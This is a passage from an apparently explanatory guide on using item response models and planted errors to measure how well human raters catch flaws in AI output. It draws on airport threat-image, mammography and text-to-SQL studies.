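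The team should also leave out one of the twenty errors at a time and predict its difficulty from a line fitted to the other nineteen. These predictions should be more accurate than giving every error the average human difficulty, a standard that all ten models failed to meet on the Brazilian exam. If they aren't, the remaining forty errors need an ordinary human pilot.

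## Comparing raters and keeping the set calibrated over time

Once the team knows how hard each error is to catch, it can measure raters who took no part in the pilot. The analyst treats the errors' difficulties and discriminations as known and estimates the ability that best explains each rater's catches and misses.

### Scoring a new rater

Suppose a new rater reviews twenty errors, ten with a difficulty of −1 and ten with a difficulty of 1.5, all with a discrimination of 1.2. They catch eight of the easier errors and three of the harder ones (all numbers invented). Because the discriminations are equal, the most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of catches is 11:

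10σ(1.2(θ + 1)) + 10σ(1.2(θ − 1.5)) = 11

The solution is θ = 0.53. At that ability the twenty errors provide information of 4.3, which gives a standard error of 1/√4.3, or 0.48, and a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.5. The company's average specialist, at 1.0, is well inside this interval and its average generalist, at −0.5, is only just outside, so twenty errors are too few to show which group the rater resembles.

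A rater who catches every error needs a prior, as does an error that every rater catches, but using different priors for different raters can make comparisons unfair. With a prior whose standard deviation is 1, the rater described above gets an ability estimate of about 0.3 if the prior is centred on the average generalist and about 0.6 if it is centred on the average specialist. The team should use the same prior for everyone it wants to compare so that job titles don't affect the scores.

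Few people can interpret an ability of 0.53, so it helps to convert it into an expected catch rate on a fixed reference set. Suppose that set has equal numbers of errors at difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, again with a discrimination of 1.2. The rater's chances of catching them are 95%, 65% and 15%, which average 58%. The ends of the ability interval correspond to 43% and 73%. Raters don't need to have reviewed the reference set, so the team can use their expected catch rates to compare people who saw different errors.

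These intervals ignore the uncertainty in the difficulties. If each difficulty has an independent standard error of 0.32, this uncertainty adds an error of about 0.07 logits to the estimate of a rater's ability, which is too small to matter much. The added error is much the same for all raters who review the same planted errors, so it mostly cancels when the team compares those raters.

### Comparing groups and conditions

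If two raters' estimated abilities each have a standard error of 0.48, they must differ by about 1.3 logits for the difference to be statistically significant. Groups are easier to compare. With 30 trained and 30 untrained raters, and abilities that have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 0.29. Longer tests would barely help, because measuring every rater perfectly would only reduce that standard error to 0.26.

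Testing the same 30 people before and after training works better. If their individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gain has a standard error of 0.15. The raters need different errors the second time, since they may remember the first ones. Half of the raters should start with one set and half with the other, so that a mistake in estimating the sets' relative difficulty cancels out.

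A good training course could seem ineffective if the team tests it with easy errors. When discrimination is 1, a gain of 0.8 logits in ability raises the catch rate from 50% to 69%, but from 95% only to 98%. The team should also compare false alarms, because the course may only have made people stricter.

Comparing raters with and without AI assistance is harder, because the pilot measured how difficult the errors are for people working alone. A tool that finds wrong figures but misses omissions makes only the wrong figures easier to catch, so a single change in rater ability can't describe its effect. The team can report the gain for each type of error, or recalibrate the errors with raters who use the tool.

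The best unaided raters may also not be the best with a tool. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) fitted an item response model to 667 people's work on reasoning problems with and without AI, and found that the ability to solve problems alone was distinct from the ability to solve them with AI. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. The study is evidence by analogy, since its participants weren't looking for planted errors.

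### Linking a new round to the old scale

Suppose the company runs another round a year later, with 40 new raters, some new errors and five anchor errors from the pilot. The software sets the new raters' average ability to zero, so the two rounds' scales have different zero points. The table shows invented difficulties for the anchors.

| Anchor | Pilot | New round | Pilot minus new round |
|---|---|---|---|
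| 1 | −1.2 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.5 |

The first four anchors look about half a logit easier in the new round, probably because the new raters are half a logit better than the pilot raters. Adding 0.5 to every new ability and difficulty puts them on the pilot's scale, so a new error with a difficulty of 0.3 moves to 0.8. Under the 2PL, the unit may differ too, so the analyst has to stretch or shrink the new scale until the anchors are equally spread out in both rounds.

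Anchor 5 has become much easier than the others, perhaps because raters have told one another about it. Including it would raise the shift from 0.5 to 0.7. But the change could also be due to chance. If 40 raters reviewed each anchor in each round, each difference has a standard error of about 0.45, and the chance that at least one of five sound anchors would differ this much from the rest is roughly one in five. Before dropping anchor 5, the team should look for other signs of a leak, such as unusually fast reviews or reports with nearly identical wording.

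### Adding new errors while the old ones stay fixed

This kind of linking requires enough responses to estimate the anchors' difficulties again in every round. *Item Parameter Estimation of the 2PL IRT Model With Fixed Ability Estimates* (Fu, Ho and Tan, 2025) studies an alternative for tests in which many old questions now get fewer than 150 answers. With planted errors, each rater would review some old errors and a few new ones. The analyst would estimate the rater's ability from the old errors alone, using their stored difficulties and discriminations, then hold that ability fixed while fitting the new errors, which would take only an ordinary logistic regression for each one.

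Fu and colleagues applied the method to 8,527 people who each answered 40 old questions and one of six sets of new ones. Each of the 115 new questions received between 1,376 and 2,850 answers, far more than a planted error is likely to get.

Errors in the ability estimates can make the new curves too flat. If abilities have a true standard deviation of 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.48, the estimates are more spread out than the real abilities, and the new discriminations come out about a fifth too low. A prior for ability reduces this problem by pulling the estimates together. In simulations, Fu and colleagues generally got the most accurate results by combining such a prior with priors for the new questions based on the existing questions.

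The method's main weakness is that it assumes the old errors have not changed. When Fu and colleagues altered the difficulty of half the old questions by up to 0.5 without updating the stored values, the estimates of ability and of the new questions' difficulty became biased. Leaks of planted errors could bias the estimates in the same way. If every old error has become half a logit easier, the model will overestimate every rater's ability and every new error's difficulty by half a logit. The data will still fit the model well, so the team may not notice.

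### Four years of planted images at an airport

Airport security has a detailed record of what happens to a planted set over long use, though it is only an analogy to reviewing AI output. In threat image projection, a computer inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items into images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. About 2.9% of bags had a planted image. When a screener reported a threat, the system immediately revealed whether it was planted.

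The study used classical test theory, which treats each screener's hit rate as a true value plus random error and doesn't estimate a difficulty for each image. The computer chose images at random, so differences in difficulty should average out once a screener has seen enough images. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had recommended accounting for each image's difficulty, which an item response model does directly.

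To find out how many images were enough, Buser and colleagues repeatedly split each screener's images into two random halves and correlated the hit rates across screeners. This gives the reliability of the hit rates, the share of their variation that isn't noise. The Spearman–Brown formula then predicts the reliability r for any number of images n:

r/(1 − r) = n × r₁/(1 − r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of a single image. Raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the left side from 2.3 to 9, so it takes almost four times as many images. The table shows how many images each screener needed in three of the eight half-years.

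| Half-year | Images for 0.7 | Images for 0.8 | Images for 0.9 | Screeners with too few for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 | 16% |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 | 16% |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 | 53% |

The average hit rate was below 90% for the first five half-years, then rose above that. As more screeners approached the maximum, the real differences between their hit rates shrank faster than the measurement error did. The Rasch model predicts the same effect, because very easy items provide little information. If the spread of abilities stays the same, raising the average hit rate from 88% to 94% (invented figures) nearly doubles the number of images needed.

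Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a low score could send a screener to compulsory retraining. By the eighth half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to reach that level, partly because more of them worked part-time in other areas or on systems outside the study.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images as the average hit rate approaches 90%. This should restore reliability, but the raw hit rate will then fall even if the screeners are as good as before. A team that has calibrated the new images can avoid this problem by tracking ability instead.

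### Better raters or familiar errors

Buser and colleagues could not determine why the hit rate rose. The screeners may have improved through experience, training or better selection, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, so as many as 60% of the originals could have remained after four years. But a screener who saw the average of 345 images per half-year over those four years would have seen each of the roughly 2,000 stored images only once or twice, and each object, which was stored from four angles, five or six times.

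Familiarity with particular targets can raise detection. University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) describes experiments in which people detected more targets while the same images recurred, then did much worse when unfamiliar targets from the same categories appeared. Working screeners in British aviation security showed the same drop when their test images were replaced.

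McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, measured how much of people's improvement came from familiarity with particular targets and how much came from general skill. Sixteen people searched X-ray images of bags for knives. In the first four sessions, each person's knives came from one set of four, and the hit rate rose from 71% to 80%. In the fifth session, the knives came from another set and the rate fell to 76%, so about half of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar knives. Half of the participants practised on one set and half on the other, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't explain the drop. False alarms stayed at about 4%.

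Reused anchor errors alone could not have shown this. If f is the advantage that familiarity gives a rater, the model becomes:

logit P = a(θ + f − b)

Suppose raters start with an average ability of 0, and a year later their results on the same errors imply an average of 0.8. The data determine only the sum of ability (θ) and familiarity with the errors (f), so an ability gain of 0.8 with no familiarity fits exactly as well as a gain of 0.3 with a familiarity of 0.5. Anchors can reveal a single leaked error, because it becomes easier relative to the others, but they can't detect familiarity that makes all the anchors easier by the same amount.

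Reserve errors solve this problem. The team calibrates them in the pilot along with the rest but doesn't show them to the raters it plans to follow, so f is zero when those raters first see them. If the raters' average ability started at 0 and is now 0.8 on the familiar errors and 0.3 on the reserve errors, the skill gain is 0.3 and familiarity accounts for the other 0.5. For a typical error with a = 1 and b = 0, the catch rate rises from 50% to 69% if raters have seen the error before, but only to 57% if they haven't.

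The team has to estimate the reserve errors' difficulties before raters become familiar with the other errors. If it instead writes new errors a year later and calibrates them using inflated abilities, their difficulties will be inflated too, and the gap between 0.8 and 0.3 will disappear. The team should also choose the reserve at random from the whole pool, so that it contains the same types of error. If each rater reviews only some blocks in a rotation, a block that a rater hasn't reviewed can serve as that person's reserve, provided colleagues haven't described its errors.

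With 30 raters who each review five reserve errors, the estimate of f has a standard error of roughly 0.2 logits. Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the five difficulties exactly, so adding errors helps more than adding raters. Each rater can review a reserve error only once, so a team that uses five every half-year needs thirty for three years. *University at Buffalo's* article goes further and recommends that test targets essentially never repeat. A team can avoid repeating errors for any one rater and still calibrate them by showing the same error to different raters.

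Reserve errors don't reveal every kind of familiarity. Raters may learn what planted errors look like in general, perhaps because an inserted sentence differs in style from the text around it. They would then catch more reserve errors too, without getting any better at catching natural ones.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted-error scores can rank raters correctly on natural errors and still give the wrong catch rates. Suppose two raters catch 90% and 80% of the planted errors, and natural errors are one logit harder for both. They would then catch about 77% and 60% of the natural errors, so the ranking holds but the planted errors overstate both catch rates.

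Buser and colleagues examined both predictions using covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had 1.46 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Some of this association may reflect strictness, which the study could not measure because it had no usable data on false alarms.

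The hit rate was higher on planted images than in the covert tests, so Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% to catch 90% of real threats. The 79% isn't the catch rate for real threats either, because it depends on which tests the auditors chose. Compared with the easiest tests, the odds of success were about a third as high in tests of medium difficulty and about an eighth as high in the hardest tests. Both differences are much larger than the effect of one standard deviation in screener performance. But staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after each test, when they may have known the result.

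In other studies, the test cases have been harder than ordinary ones. The bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT were harder for people to find than natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports that radiologists had an average sensitivity of 69% on test sets and 87% in practice. But the test figure covers every case that experts would have recalled for further examination, while the clinical figure covers only cancers. When Miglioretti and colleagues counted only cancers and compared readings of the same mammograms, sensitivity was 72–83% on the tests and 73–83% in the clinic, where other radiologists had done most of the readings.

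The tests also varied in how well they predicted which radiologists were better in practice. The rank correlation between sensitivity on the test and in practice was 0.46 for test sets with 15 cancers, chosen to be harder to detect, and close to zero for sets with 30 cancers. Chance probably weakened these correlations, because each radiologist's clinical sensitivity was estimated from only about 26 cancers on average.

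The gap between planted and natural errors can be very large when the experimenter plants only the kinds of error reviewers already look for. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers that fail its automated checks. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 examples of each.

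| Type of answer | Share withheld |
|---|---|
| Planted errors, four kinds that fixed rules check | 100% |
| Planted errors, four kinds that an AI judge checks | 70–90% |
| Wrong answers that the system really produced | 43.7% |
| Correct answers | 35.7% |

The system withheld real wrong answers only slightly more often than correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. Even for incomplete answers, the planted errors it withheld least often, d′ was about 1.0. The developers had built the checks to catch a list of known failures, and the planted errors came from that list. Real mistakes can be subtler, such as a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked. Venkat and Anjali conclude that planting errors overstates real-world detection.

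No people searched for errors in this study, and an AI model decided which of the real answers were wrong. But a similar problem could affect human raters. If a company trains its raters with a checklist and plants errors from the same checklist, a high catch rate may show only that the raters follow the checklist.

To estimate the real catch rate, a team needs natural errors that someone other than the raters has found. It can draw a random sample of outputs the raters have already reviewed, have experts search them thoroughly, and count how many of the flaws the raters had reported. If 5% of outputs contain a flaw, finding 40 flaws takes about 800 expert reviews, and the catch rate then has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The experts will miss some flaws too, probably the hardest ones, so the true catch rate is likely to be lower than the estimate.

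If several raters reviewed each output, the analyst can hold the raters' abilities fixed and estimate the natural errors' difficulties, as for any new error. The average difference in difficulty between the natural and planted errors shows how far to adjust the predicted catch rates. If raters with higher ability on planted errors don't catch more of the natural ones, the planted errors measure a different skill, and adjusting the predicted catch rates won't make them accurate.
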